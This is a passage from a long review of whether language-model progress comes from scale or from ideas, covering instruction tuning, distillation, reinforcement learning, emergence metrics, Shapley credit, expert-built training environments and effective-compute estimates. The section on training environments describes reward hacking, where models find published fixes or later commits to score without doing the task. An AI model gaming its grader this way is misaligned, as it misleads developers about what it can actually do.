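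Instruction tuning showed a similar threshold a few months earlier. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote 62 existing datasets as instructions, such as a request to translate a sentence. They fine-tuned a model on most kinds of task and tested it on the kinds they had left out. The largest version, a 137-billion-parameter model called FLAN, beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model was given examples in the prompt.

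The team repeated the experiment at five sizes. Tuning improved performance on unseen tasks at 68 and 137 billion parameters, but made it worse at 8 billion, 2 billion and 422 million. They suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks used up a small model's capacity, while a large model had room left to learn how to follow instructions in general. They tested nothing between 8 and 68 billion parameters, so the threshold could be anywhere in that range.

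### Smaller models catch up

The capacity explanation soon looked doubtful. The catalogue *Transformer models* (2023) lists Google's later Flan-T5 models at 80 million to 11 billion parameters and says they were tuned on 1,836 tasks. Google would have had little reason to tune models of these sizes on so many tasks if 40 could use up the capacity of a model with 8 billion parameters. OpenAI's raters had also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3. They judged responses to customers' requests rather than to unseen kinds of task, so this doesn't directly contradict FLAN's result, but it shows that a small model can learn to follow instructions from suitable data.

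Small base models have also become much better. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured a GSM8K score of 55.7 per cent for the base version of Qwen-2.5-1.5B. The largest PaLM, with 360 times as many parameters, scored 56.9 per cent with chain-of-thought prompting. Qwen's developers used a lot of synthetic data in pretraining, and the model may have seen similar problems, so some of this improvement could be limited to problems of this kind.

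Distillation lowered the threshold further. DeepSeek fine-tuned small open models on 800,000 examples generated with R1. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9 per cent on the 2024 AIME and the one with 7 billion scored 55.5 per cent, compared with 9.3 per cent for GPT-4o. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, however, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 33.8 per cent, below GPT-4o's 49.9 per cent.

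Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, ran a more controlled test. They had one teacher model answer the same questions with its reasoning switched on and with it off, then trained student models of five sizes on each set of answers. When the questions covered many subjects, the reasoning improved every student's score on open-ended mathematics, from 17.7 to 22.4 per cent at 0.5 billion parameters and from 53.6 to 74.7 per cent at 14 billion.

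With a smaller set of questions, all on mathematics, the reasoning reduced the smallest student's score from 14.5 to 9.2 per cent but added 3 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 15 points at 14 billion. The method was the same for both sets of questions, so the model size it required depended on the training data.

A small model can apparently learn to use long reasoning that someone first had to obtain from a much larger one, so the success of small students doesn't show that large models were unnecessary. The teacher in that experiment had 235 billion parameters, and R1 has 671 billion.

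### Which models benefit from reinforcement learning

DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model and on a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Neither improved much on the AIME. Their answers grew longer but became repetitive. The method began to work when DeepSeek moved to models with 32 billion parameters or more. The company concluded that success depends heavily on the base model's capacity.

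Capacity cannot be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek later succeeded with another 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2-Math. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3 per cent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9 per cent for the instruction-tuned version. Qwen2-Math was released before OpenAI's o1, so it was probably not trained on the output of reasoning models, though it was a specialist mathematics model.

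DeepSeek also compared reinforcement learning with distillation, using two copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. It trained one with reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps and fine-tuned the other on R1's output. The distilled model scored 72.6 per cent on the AIME and 57.2 on a coding benchmark, while the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 47.0 and 40.2. DeepSeek recommended distillation for small models, but thought that progress beyond the best existing systems might still need larger base models and more reinforcement learning.

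Whether distillation or reinforcement learning works better may depend on how much effort goes into each. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning beat distillation in Qwen models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Some of its distillation sets were built on only about 1,000 questions, far fewer than DeepSeek's 800,000 examples, which might explain the difference.

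Zeng's team applied the same simple training recipe, with about 8,000 mathematics problems, to ten base models. Average scores rose for all ten, including the smallest, which has 0.5 billion parameters. Which tests a model improved on depended on what it could already do. On the AIME, averaged over 32 attempts, the smallest Qwen rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen from 4.5 to 27.2 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B stayed at 0.2 per cent, while a Qwen model of about the same size rose from 0.3 to 15.6 per cent.

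The pattern on GSM8K was almost the reverse. Llama-3.1-8B improved by 39.5 points, while the largest Qwen, which had started at 92.9 per cent, gained only 3. If someone had tested only on GSM8K, reinforcement learning would have looked like a technique for weak models. Reinforcement learning seems to help most on problems that a model can solve occasionally, as expected, because the model learns nothing when every attempt fails. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) similarly found that a base model's pass@k is a good guide to its score after reinforcement learning.

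Developers can prepare a model for reinforcement learning without enlarging it. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) compared how much reinforcement learning improved a Qwen and a Llama model, both with 3 billion parameters, on a number puzzle. Qwen improved far more, and even before this training it tended to check its work and go back when an approach failed. When the researchers first trained Llama on text with many examples of these habits, it improved about as much as Qwen. *Where RL Breaks* (2026) cites another experiment in which training Llama on hundreds of billions of tokens of mathematics and worked reasoning had a similar effect.

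*PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) studied seven base models with 3 to 24 billion parameters. Most stayed near zero on the AIME when reinforcement learning was applied directly. When the models first received about 27 billion tokens of midtraining, their average after reinforcement learning across six benchmarks rose from under 12 to between 29 and 42. The choice of midtraining data mattered much more than the choice of reinforcement learning problems, which changed the average by less than 2 points. Many models that had seemed too small for reinforcement learning had therefore lacked adequate midtraining.

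Larger models still benefited more from the method in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which trained models on tasks without checkable answers. Judges preferred the trained version to its own base model 54.6 per cent of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 75.2 per cent at 14 billion, where 50 per cent would mean no improvement. The method did very little for the smallest model, but its benefit grew steadily with size rather than appearing suddenly at some point.

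A technique may also fail in a small model because its inventors tuned it for large ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) found that the usual reward, which requires the answer to match exactly, was a poor starting point for a small model that searches for information. The paper recommends designing rewards for small models separately.

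### How scoring can create a threshold

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) objected that the sudden appearance of these abilities often results from how researchers score answers.

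Suppose an answer has L tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and the researchers give credit only if the whole answer is right. If the tokens are independent,

accuracy ≈ p^L

When all five tokens of an answer must be correct, a model that gets each token right 50 per cent of the time scores 3 per cent, and one that gets each right 90 per cent of the time scores 59 per cent. If per-token accuracy rises steadily as models grow, the score stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply.

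Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted how many digits were wrong, the sudden jump became a smooth improvement. When they used more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two measures, one that required an exact match and one that gave all-or-nothing credit for multiple-choice answers.

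The same arithmetic can make a technique appear to need a large model. Suppose a technique raises the chance of getting each step right by 10 percentage points in every model, and a problem has five steps that must all be right. A small model that goes from 40 to 50 per cent on each step improves from 1 to 3 per cent on the whole problem. A large model that goes from 80 to 90 per cent on each step improves from 33 to 59 per cent. The technique adds 2 points to the small model's score and 26 to the large model's, although it improved each step by the same amount in both. In relative terms the small model gained more, since its score tripled while the large model's slightly less than doubled.

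Strict scoring can hide a small gain in this way, but it can't make a score fall when every step has become more reliable. It therefore doesn't explain why chain-of-thought prompting lowered the GSM8K score of all seven models with under 10 billion parameters that the 2022 team tested, or why FLAN's small models got worse on unseen tasks. The metric objection also matters less to users who need the whole answer, because a sum with four correct digits out of five is still wrong.

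Some jumps in ability still appear under metrics that can change gradually. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on two multiple-choice exams by the probability they gave to the correct answer. Scores still began to rise only once pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. A loss threshold would help explain why the model size at which abilities appear has changed, since a small model can reach a lower loss by training on more text.

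Chance also affects where a threshold appears. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes earlier work in which models of the same size either solved a task reliably or failed completely, depending on the random numbers used to start training. Larger models were more likely to succeed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found the same split on an addition task, even with a continuous measure. An experiment with one model at each size, as in the chain-of-thought and FLAN papers, could therefore put the threshold in the wrong place. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, which seems right.

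### Dividing the credit

Whether or not a threshold is sharp, a technique may be worth much more in a large model than in a small one. Some changes of architecture behave this way too, with savings that grow with compute. It then becomes difficult to say how much of a gain came from size and how much from the technique. Take four invented scores:

| | Without the technique | With the technique |
|---|---|---|
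| Small model | 10 | 10 |
| Large model | 20 | 60 |

Going from the small model without the technique to the large model with it adds 50 points. A developer who adds the technique first gains nothing from it, and then gains 50 points from size. A developer who enlarges the model first gains 10 points from size and then 40 from the technique. The gain credited to each change therefore depends on the order in which they are made, even though both developers end up with the same model.

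One common solution is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. It averages what each factor adds over all the orders in which the factors could be introduced. The technique adds 0 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its share is 20. Size adds 10 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so its share is 30. Of the 50 points in total, 40 appear only when the developer has both, and the Shapley value splits those equally. That is a reasonable convention, but no experiment could show that an equal split is more accurate than any other.

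The result also depends on which small model the comparison starts from. The rule gives size 63 per cent of the credit for the improvement in PaLM's GSM8K score between the 8-billion-parameter model without chain of thought and the 540-billion-parameter model with it. If the comparison starts at 62 billion parameters instead, with the same final system and prompting method, size gets 37 per cent.

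A gain can therefore be due to both scale and an idea, if most of it would not have happened without each of them. The two explanations conflict only when someone says the gain was "just" one or the other. In the invented example, size alone delivers 10 of the 50 points, so the gain was not just scaling on the narrow reading, which holds the recipe fixed. It was not just the technique either. A supporter of Amodei's broad reading could add that chain-of-thought prompting required only eight short worked examples, and that somebody was bound to try it once models were good enough. That is plausible, but most of the gain still depended on the idea, however easy it was to find.

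It is more useful to ask whether size or the technique alone would have been enough, and whether relying on it would have been practical. Chain-of-thought prompting was clearly not enough for the 8-billion-parameter PaLM. Size might have been enough eventually, but the model needed looks impractically large. Without chain of thought, PaLM's score rose by 8.3 points between 62 and 540 billion parameters. If each further ninefold increase in size had added the same amount, matching the 56.9 per cent achieved with chain of thought would have taken a model more than 20,000 times larger than the largest PaLM. This extrapolation is crude, but the true figure would have to be very much lower for size alone to have been practical.

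A larger model trained on plain answers can also match a smaller one trained on reasoning while using less compute. In Boizard's experiment, a 3-billion-parameter student trained on reasoning scored 55.4 per cent on open-ended mathematics, slightly more than a 14-billion-parameter student trained on plain answers. But the reasoning was 5 to 20 times longer than the plain answers, so it took more compute to train on and to generate. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7-billion-parameter student trained on plain answers matched the 3-billion-parameter reasoning student with a fifth of the training compute. Reasoning became competitive for the compute it used only on open-ended tasks, and mainly from 7 billion parameters upwards.

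Those costs appear to cover only the fine-tuning, so the comparison favours the larger students, whose base models also cost more to pretrain. The omission matters only to developers who have to pretrain a base model rather than download one for free.

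## Expert data and training environments: is human engineering hidden inside scaling?

Reinforcement learning needs problems to practise on and a way to score the attempts. Developers could gather much of this material cheaply for mathematics and programming, but to train models for office work, law or medicine, they now pay people, often experts in the field, to produce it. If every new skill takes a new batch of human work, the gains look more like ordinary engineering than scaling. They look much more like what Amodei's broad reading of the hypothesis predicts if a limited amount of such work also teaches skills that nobody prepared exercises for.

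### What people supply

Developers mainly buy four things:

- Worked solutions, which experts write for instruction tuning.
- Preference labels, like those that OpenAI's contractors supplied for InstructGPT.
- Rubrics. An expert lists what a good answer should contain and how many points each item earns. A lawyer's rubric for summarising a contract might give three points for spotting an unusual liability clause, two for the right termination date and one for plain language. A language model can then mark thousands of summaries against the list.
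- RL environments. These are simulated workplaces where a model can attempt tasks and receive a score.

Software engineers usually build the environment itself. According to Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, contractors from the relevant profession then design the tasks, write the expected solutions and decide what earns a reward. (This is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.)

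### Inside one environment

For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain collected the views of 18 people at environment suppliers and AI laboratories. One of their examples is a copy of Excel in which the model has to build a pivot table, a kind of summary table, showing revenue by region. Every part of this environment draws on human knowledge.

The task is an instruction and a file of raw data. Someone who knows office work has to choose a request that employees really make and add the usual difficulties, such as a region spelled two ways.

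The sandbox is a sealed-off copy of the software. The model can make mistakes there without damaging anyone's files, and the developer can run thousands of sandboxes at once. Engineers have to match the original software closely enough that habits the model learns in the sandbox still work in the original. One laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that suppliers often have an AI hastily build a buggy copy of a website, which is useless for training.

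The tools are the actions the model can take, such as clicking, typing or running code. The designer also decides whether the model receives a screenshot or a structured list of what is on the screen, which changes how much it has to learn.

The grader compares the finished spreadsheet with a reference solution, so the designer has to define success precisely. If the grader checks only the totals, a model could calculate them another way, type them in and get full marks without making a pivot table. But a grader that requires the exact layout of the reference will fail good work.

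Finally, someone has to adjust the difficulty of the tasks, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail or all succeed. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Once the model succeeds about 70 per cent of the time, a developer may discard the task and move on to harder ones. If the model never succeeds, a second person may have to try the task to check whether it is possible.

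### How models exploit the grader

Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality in a training environment. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the designer intended. A model asked to fix a bug might search the web for the published solution, or look for the fix in later changes in the project's version history. Designers have to find and block each of these routes, and one supplier said this takes "many many iterations". Much of the human work in building an environment therefore goes into anticipating how a model could cheat.

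Graders can also be wrong without any cheating. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bug-fixing tasks that people had already screened for faults. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), reports that 59.4 per cent of the 138 tasks checked had real problems. Those 138 may not have been typical, but the result is worrying because software is one of the easiest fields to grade automatically.

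### What the work costs

Prices vary a lot with the difficulty of the work. These are some reported figures:

| Item | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of an ordinary website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One record of a user's actions, in China | Up to 1,000–3,000 yuan (about $150–440) | Huxiu |
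| One record of a complete piece of work, in China | Up to about 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) | Huxiu |

Exclusive rights cost four or five times as much. Recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour to train models in October 2026, according to *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026).

Total spending is harder to establish. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. The investment firm Wing VC, in *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, put Anthropic's spending on coding and computer-use environments at only tens of millions of dollars a year, under contracts signed in 2025. Wing VC invests in start-ups, so it had little reason to make this market look small. Both figures may be right, since the $1 billion was a plan rather than money spent, and Wing VC's estimate covers the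 start of a fast-growing business.

The figures for Mercor, which recruits experts for AI companies, are firmer. They come from a financial document that The Information obtained and 茄子 (2026) summarised for a Chinese technology site in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than a year earlier, and about 91 per cent of it came from companies that build AI models. It pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to contractors. If they all earned $400 an hour, that would buy about a million hours of work in six months. Most presumably earn less, so the total is probably higher.

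Mercor's competitors include Surge, Handshake and Turing, and Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 newer companies that sell environments. The expert-data and environment businesses increasingly overlap. Mercor bought one of the newcomers, Deeptune, in July 2026, as Riley reported in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (2026). Chinese laboratories also buy from American suppliers. The six largest spend about $500 million a year on this, according to a Forbes estimate cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), but the estimate covers all kinds of data and has no separate figure for environments.

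These sums are still small next to the cost of compute. Josh You estimates in Epoch AI's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026) that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Mercor's revenue from all model companies over six months was less than 6 per cent of that, although the $10 billion presumably includes the cost of serving customers.

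A small share of the budget can still matter a great deal, because a bad task wastes the compute spent on it. The supplier Mechanize estimates that developers use about $2,400 of compute on each task during training, which would make a $1,000 task look like good value. Mechanize has a commercial interest in a high estimate, and the figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If each attempt costs $1 and there are 64 attempts on each of five occasions, the total is only $320.

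*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that expert data and training environments almost certainly improve the models, since companies would not otherwise spend billions of dollars a year on them. That is reasonable but not conclusive, because companies in a race may buy whatever their rivals are buying. Huxiu offers better evidence, reporting that Chinese laboratories have begun to train models with and without a supplier's data and to blacklist suppliers whose data doesn't help.

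Developers have good reason to check the expert data they buy. Huxiu's article *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through several layers of subcontractors until the price per item was 1.5 to 3 yuan. The first 5 per cent of the data was careful work and the rest was padding. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that experts are fairly easy to find, but that it is hard to manage many of them and make sure they aren't using a language model to do the work. This is a problem for the intermediate reading of "just scaling", which needs a predictable return on an input that money can buy. A developer who doubles an order for expert data may not get twice as much data of the same quality.

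### The bitter lesson

People often invoke Sutton's *Bitter Lesson* in this debate, and often loosely. Its central claim is that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Sutton reasoned that computation keeps getting cheaper, while researchers tend to work as though the amount available to them were fixed. From the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, he drew a pattern:

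1. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system.
2. This always helps in the short term, and they find it satisfying.
3. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even hold it back.
4. The breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, which scales up search and learning.

The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. This dismayed the many researchers who had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs.

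Sutton wrote that building in human knowledge and relying on computation need not conflict, but that in practice they do, partly because time spent on one is time not spent on the other. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he also said that AI needs "fancy algorithms", as long as they scale with computation.

By this standard, an RL environment is a mixed case. In the copy of Excel, the model learns by trial and error, as Sutton recommends. People built the copy, but people also wrote the rules of chess, and that doesn't make AlphaZero a hand-built chess player. However, one short set of rules gives a chess program endless games against an opponent that improves as it does, while a model learns little more from a spreadsheet task once it can usually solve it. A rubric is closer to what Sutton warned against, because it contains an expert's opinion of good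 work, much as the old chess programs contained a master's opinion of a good position.

### Sutton's case against language models

Many people cite *The Bitter Lesson* in support of language models, but Richard Sutton, who wrote it, is unconvinced. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Richard Sutton*), he said the models are clearly a way of using massive computation, but also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, and that would be another instance of the lesson.

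He also doubted that current methods produce good generalisation. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters, finds some solution to the problems in the training set. If several solutions fit, he said, it does not favour the one that will also work on new problems. When a model does generalise well, he said, it is because researchers tinkered until they found something that worked.

This seems too strong, because InstructGPT followed instructions in French after fine-tuning almost entirely in English, and it is hard to see what tinkering produced that ability. Sutton replies to such examples that nobody knows everything a language model has seen, so what looks like generalisation may not be generalisation. This is a real problem with web-trained models, but it equally weakens confident claims that they generalise badly.

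Khurram Javed, his former student and co-founder of the company Oak Lab, applied the criticism to material that developers generate for training. In the Sequoia interview, he asked who would produce it if all the labs' engineers went on holiday. When the interviewer objected that self-driving cars had trained successfully in simulators, Javed asked how many engineers had built those simulators. The engineers had to notice and correct each difference between the simulator and the road. Javed and Sutton want an agent to build its own simulator from experience, so it can make these corrections itself. The same point applies to the copy of Excel, which a person has to update if Microsoft moves a menu.

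### Patel's objection and Amodei's reply

In February 2026 Patel put a similar objection to Amodei, guessing at what Sutton might say. A system with the core of human learning ability would not need bespoke environments to learn Excel, PowerPoint or a web browser, just as an office worker can learn a new spreadsheet program without thousands of graded exercises. Developers build in these skills, which suggests that they lack a basic learning algorithm and are scaling the wrong thing.

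Amodei answered that Anthropic builds RL environments to give the model enough variety to generalise. It isn't trying to teach every possible skill, just as nobody pretrains a model to cover every possible document. He said this kind of generalisation appeared when OpenAI moved from GPT-1's narrow corpus to GPT-2's web text. He recalled giving an early model a list of house prices and floor areas and watching it continue the pattern with a rough linear regression, although it had never seen that exact problem.

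Amodei conceded that it is a puzzle why models train on trillions of words when people learn efficiently from far fewer. He tentatively suggested that a person's brain starts with structure supplied by evolution, while a network starts from random numbers, so training might be something between evolution and learning in one lifetime. He added that a trained model learns quickly from material in a long prompt. Patel asked why, in that case, companies were building environments to teach models to use Slack. Amodei said he could speak only for Anthropic, and repeated that the aim was generalisation.

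Laboratories probably buy training environments both for variety, to help models generalise, and for direct practice with software that their customers use. Buyers pay some $300,000 for a faithful copy of one product, but the choice of product would make little difference if variety were all that mattered. Kourabi and Patel also attribute advertised improvements in making slides and spreadsheets directly to additional RL training.

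The comparison with GPT-2 also leaves out the price. Millions of people had written GPT-2's training web pages for their own reasons, on subjects that no AI developer chose, and OpenAI could collect them for almost nothing. RL has no comparable ready-made corpus. If each task costs $1,000, a billion dollars buys a million tasks. Whether training on a million tasks produces broad ability or many separate skills depends on how much learning one task improves performance on others.

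### Does practice carry over to untrained tasks?

Suppose a developer trains a model on spreadsheet and browser tasks, and its score on new tasks of those kinds rises by 20 points. If its score on tasks in an accounting program it wasn't trained on rises by 5 points, a quarter of the gain has carried over. On Amodei's account, this fraction will grow as developers add more kinds of task. If Patel's objection is right, it will stay low, and developers will have to build a separate environment for the accounting program.

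*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) comes close to such a test. It trained agents in some simulated worlds and tested them in others. How well their skills carried over depended more on how much information the agent had to process at each step and how much planning the task required than on realism. Training on Sokoban, a simple puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, helped more in a simulated science laboratory than training on ALFWorld, a more realistic set of household chores. Simply adding information to an environment made the agents trained in it more robust in others.

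This supports Amodei's view, because it means that cheap, artificial tasks can teach something general. It also suggests that a developer who wants generalisation may be wasting money on faithful copies of websites. Fine-tuning or midtraining before RL kept the model from losing what it had learned, but weakened its performance in domains missing from the preparatory data. Letting the model reason step by step during RL helped preserve generalisation, even where it did not raise scores on the training tasks.

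Amodei also told Patel that Anthropic already sees "substantial generalization" from tasks that a program can verify to those it can't, though he gave no figures. His small remaining doubt was about tasks such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tested this kind of generalization in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. RL on ordinary chat requests, scored by a reward model, improved mathematics nearly as much as RL on mathematics problems with a checker, but transfer from mathematics to chat was much weaker. Improvement on open-ended requests required a reward model. With a checker, it soon levelled off whichever prompts the researchers used.

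That counts against Amodei's claim, at least for small models answering in a single turn without long reasoning. Even the easy improvement in mathematics may come from chat training drawing out ability the base model already had, as random rewards sometimes do, rather than from one skill teaching another.

Training on several fields together can also cause interference. *CARE-RL* (2026) tries to reduce conflicts between domains, and other recent attempts balance the tasks or train on the domains one after another. This fits the results of Cheng, Huang and colleagues, whose two models both improved at mathematics but often moved in opposite directions on other tasks. One environment supplier told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well to other abilities, and another interviewee thought demand for them might be shrinking. The evidence so far suggests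 that some practice carries over, but how much depends on the tasks and reward, which people still choose.

### Can models write their own exercises?

Even if every skill needed its own exercises, this would matter less if models could produce them. In programming, they already do much of the work. Kourabi and Patel describe the method behind SWE-rebench, a collection of software tasks, and expect that the leading laboratories do something similar:

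1. A program collects about 450,000 proposed code changes from 30,000 open-source projects.
2. Filters keep changes that solved a clearly described problem and came with tests.
3. A language model reads each project's files and writes instructions for installing it.
4. Another program runs the tests before and after the change. It keeps the task only if at least one test fails beforehand, every such test passes afterwards, and nothing else breaks.

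About 21,000 tasks remain, or just under 5 per cent. SWE-smith creates more tasks by breaking working code. It asks a model to introduce a subtle error, removes a loop, undoes an old fix or combines several bugs, and keeps the result if an existing test now fails. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub. At $1,000 each, those tasks would have cost about $25 million.

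Programmers wrote those projects and tests for their own purposes, so software has something like the free corpus that GPT-2 had. Most office work has no equivalent. A company may keep thousands of old sales reports, but hardly any come with a test of whether the report is good, so experts still write most rubrics. Some companies are trying to have models write them, which Kourabi and Patel think is promising. But a model may leave out of the rubric the same things it would overlook in an answer.

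It is unclear whether developers need less human effort for each improvement as models get stronger. They can buy a copy of a website once and reuse it for later models, and they can feed records of old attempts into midtraining. But a stronger model uses up easy tasks sooner, and harder tasks take scarcer and more expensive people to write. Handshake now employs about 800 experts full time, according to Huxiu.

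Spending gives a rough indication. Mercor's revenue grew by 70 per cent in a year, while Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year. If both are typical, developers are buying less expert work for each dollar of compute, as one would expect if Amodei is right. But several laboratories are moving this work in-house, where it doesn't appear in a supplier's revenue, and compute spending doesn't directly measure ability. A laboratory could provide much better evidence by publishing the hours of expert work behind each model and the model's scores on software for which nobody had built a training environment.

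## Converting ideas into "effective compute"

Hours of expert work, a stricter text filter and a calculator have no common unit. To compare them, researchers usually estimate how much more training compute would have brought the same improvement. This is the compute-equivalent gain, which Patel and Han used to measure the value of better data. A model's effective compute is its physical training compute multiplied by the gains from all the improvements in method. If researchers can convert every idea into compute this way, every idea may seem to be a kind of scaling.

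### One idea can have many prices

The gain f(C) of a new method over an old one is the number for which the new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old method with compute C. If f(C) is 4, the new method needs a quarter of the compute.

Some improvements are scale-invariant, meaning that f is the same at every scale. Suppose loss falls as C^−0.05 under both methods, and the new method's loss is always 10 per cent lower. Then f is (1/0.9)^20, or about 8.2, for both small and large runs. The factor is large because loss falls so slowly with compute that even a modest reduction would otherwise take much more compute.

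An improvement that makes the curve steeper is scale-dependent. Suppose loss falls as C^−0.05 under the old method and C^−0.06 under the new one, and measure C in multiples of the compute at which the two curves cross. The methods match when

(C/f)^−0.06 = C^−0.05, which gives f(C) = C^(1/6)

The new method is worth a factor of 3.2 at a thousand times the crossing point and 32 at a billion times, even though the method itself has not changed. Below the crossing point, f is less than 1, so a researcher who tried the new method only on very small models would reject it.

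Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) point out in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that one could instead fix the new method's compute and ask how many times as much compute the old method would need to match it. In the example, that factor is C^(1/5), which is 63 rather than 32 at a billion times the crossing point. The two definitions agree only when an improvement is scale-invariant.

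### How Ho's team reached 22,000

The best-known estimate of the total comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for 231 models, published between 2012 and 2023, on two sets of Wikipedia text and an older collection called the Penn Treebank. They then took Hoffmann's formula for loss and let each parameter and each token count for more as the years passed:

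N_eff = N × exp(g_N (Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × exp(g_D (Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. The team chose the rates g_N and g_D that best explain why later models had lower losses than their size and amount of text would predict. Since compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates. The team tried about 90 versions of the statistical model. In the preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

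At that pace, the compute needed halved roughly 14 times between 2014 and 2023, a reduction of about 22,000-fold. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. Physical compute accounted for 58 per cent of that growth, measured in orders of magnitude. The team also used Shapley values to divide the credit for lower prediction error, and attributed between 60 and 95 per cent of it to compute scaling.

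Ho and colleagues called the 22,000 figure a naive extrapolation. No pair of models in their data showed even a 10,000-fold saving in compute. Such a pair would be hard to find because nobody in 2014 was training language models with enormous amounts of compute. They also warned that some improvements might do little for very small models, while others might stop helping in large ones. The figure has since become a standard measure of algorithmic progress, usually cited without these warnings.

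### Pricing prompts, tools and fine-tuning

Davidson's team had already applied the same idea to techniques that developers add after pretraining. They ran no experiments of their own. They looked for published results in which a small model with some technique beat a larger model without it, and took the ratio of the two models' training compute as a minimum for the gain. Toolformer, for example, beat GPT-3 on several tests, and GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. These are some of their estimates:

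| Technique | Largest gain | Smallest gain | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer's tools | Over 20 (facts, arithmetic, dates) | None (translation) | Unchanged |
| Adding retrieval to a trained model | 43 (Wikipedia text) | Almost none (two other tests) | Up to 1.1 times |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 (SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks) | About 2 (two question-answering sets) | 5 to 50 times |
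| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 (school mathematics) | Only one test | 200 times |
| InstructGPT's training | Over 3,900 (raters' preferences) | None (many language benchmarks) | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques reviewed had a gain above 5 on at least one test, and the extra training typically took less than 1 per cent of the compute used for pretraining. The variation within each row is at least as important. The gain from tools, for example, depends on the task, because a calculator doesn't help with translation.

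The figure of 3,900 for InstructGPT also shows that these conversions can go far beyond the evidence. Fine-tuning on demonstrations raised raters' preference for the model's outputs more than a 30-fold increase in model size did, and RLHF then produced a further gain larger than that from a 130-fold increase. Davidson and colleagues multiplied the two to get 3,900. But the largest model tested was only about 130 times the size of the smallest, so nobody has seen what a 3,900-fold increase would do. They conceded that the figure was too optimistic because InstructGPT had been trained directly to win raters' approval.

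Their largest estimate was for Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM that the company fine-tuned on scientific papers with the mathematical notation left intact. Using a straight-line fit, they estimated that Minerva with majority voting had a gain of 1,200,000 on the MATH problems. They thought some of these fitted estimates were implausibly high. A very large gain may mean that an idea is very good, but it may also mean that extra pretraining compute does little for that test.

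### Looking for the 22,000

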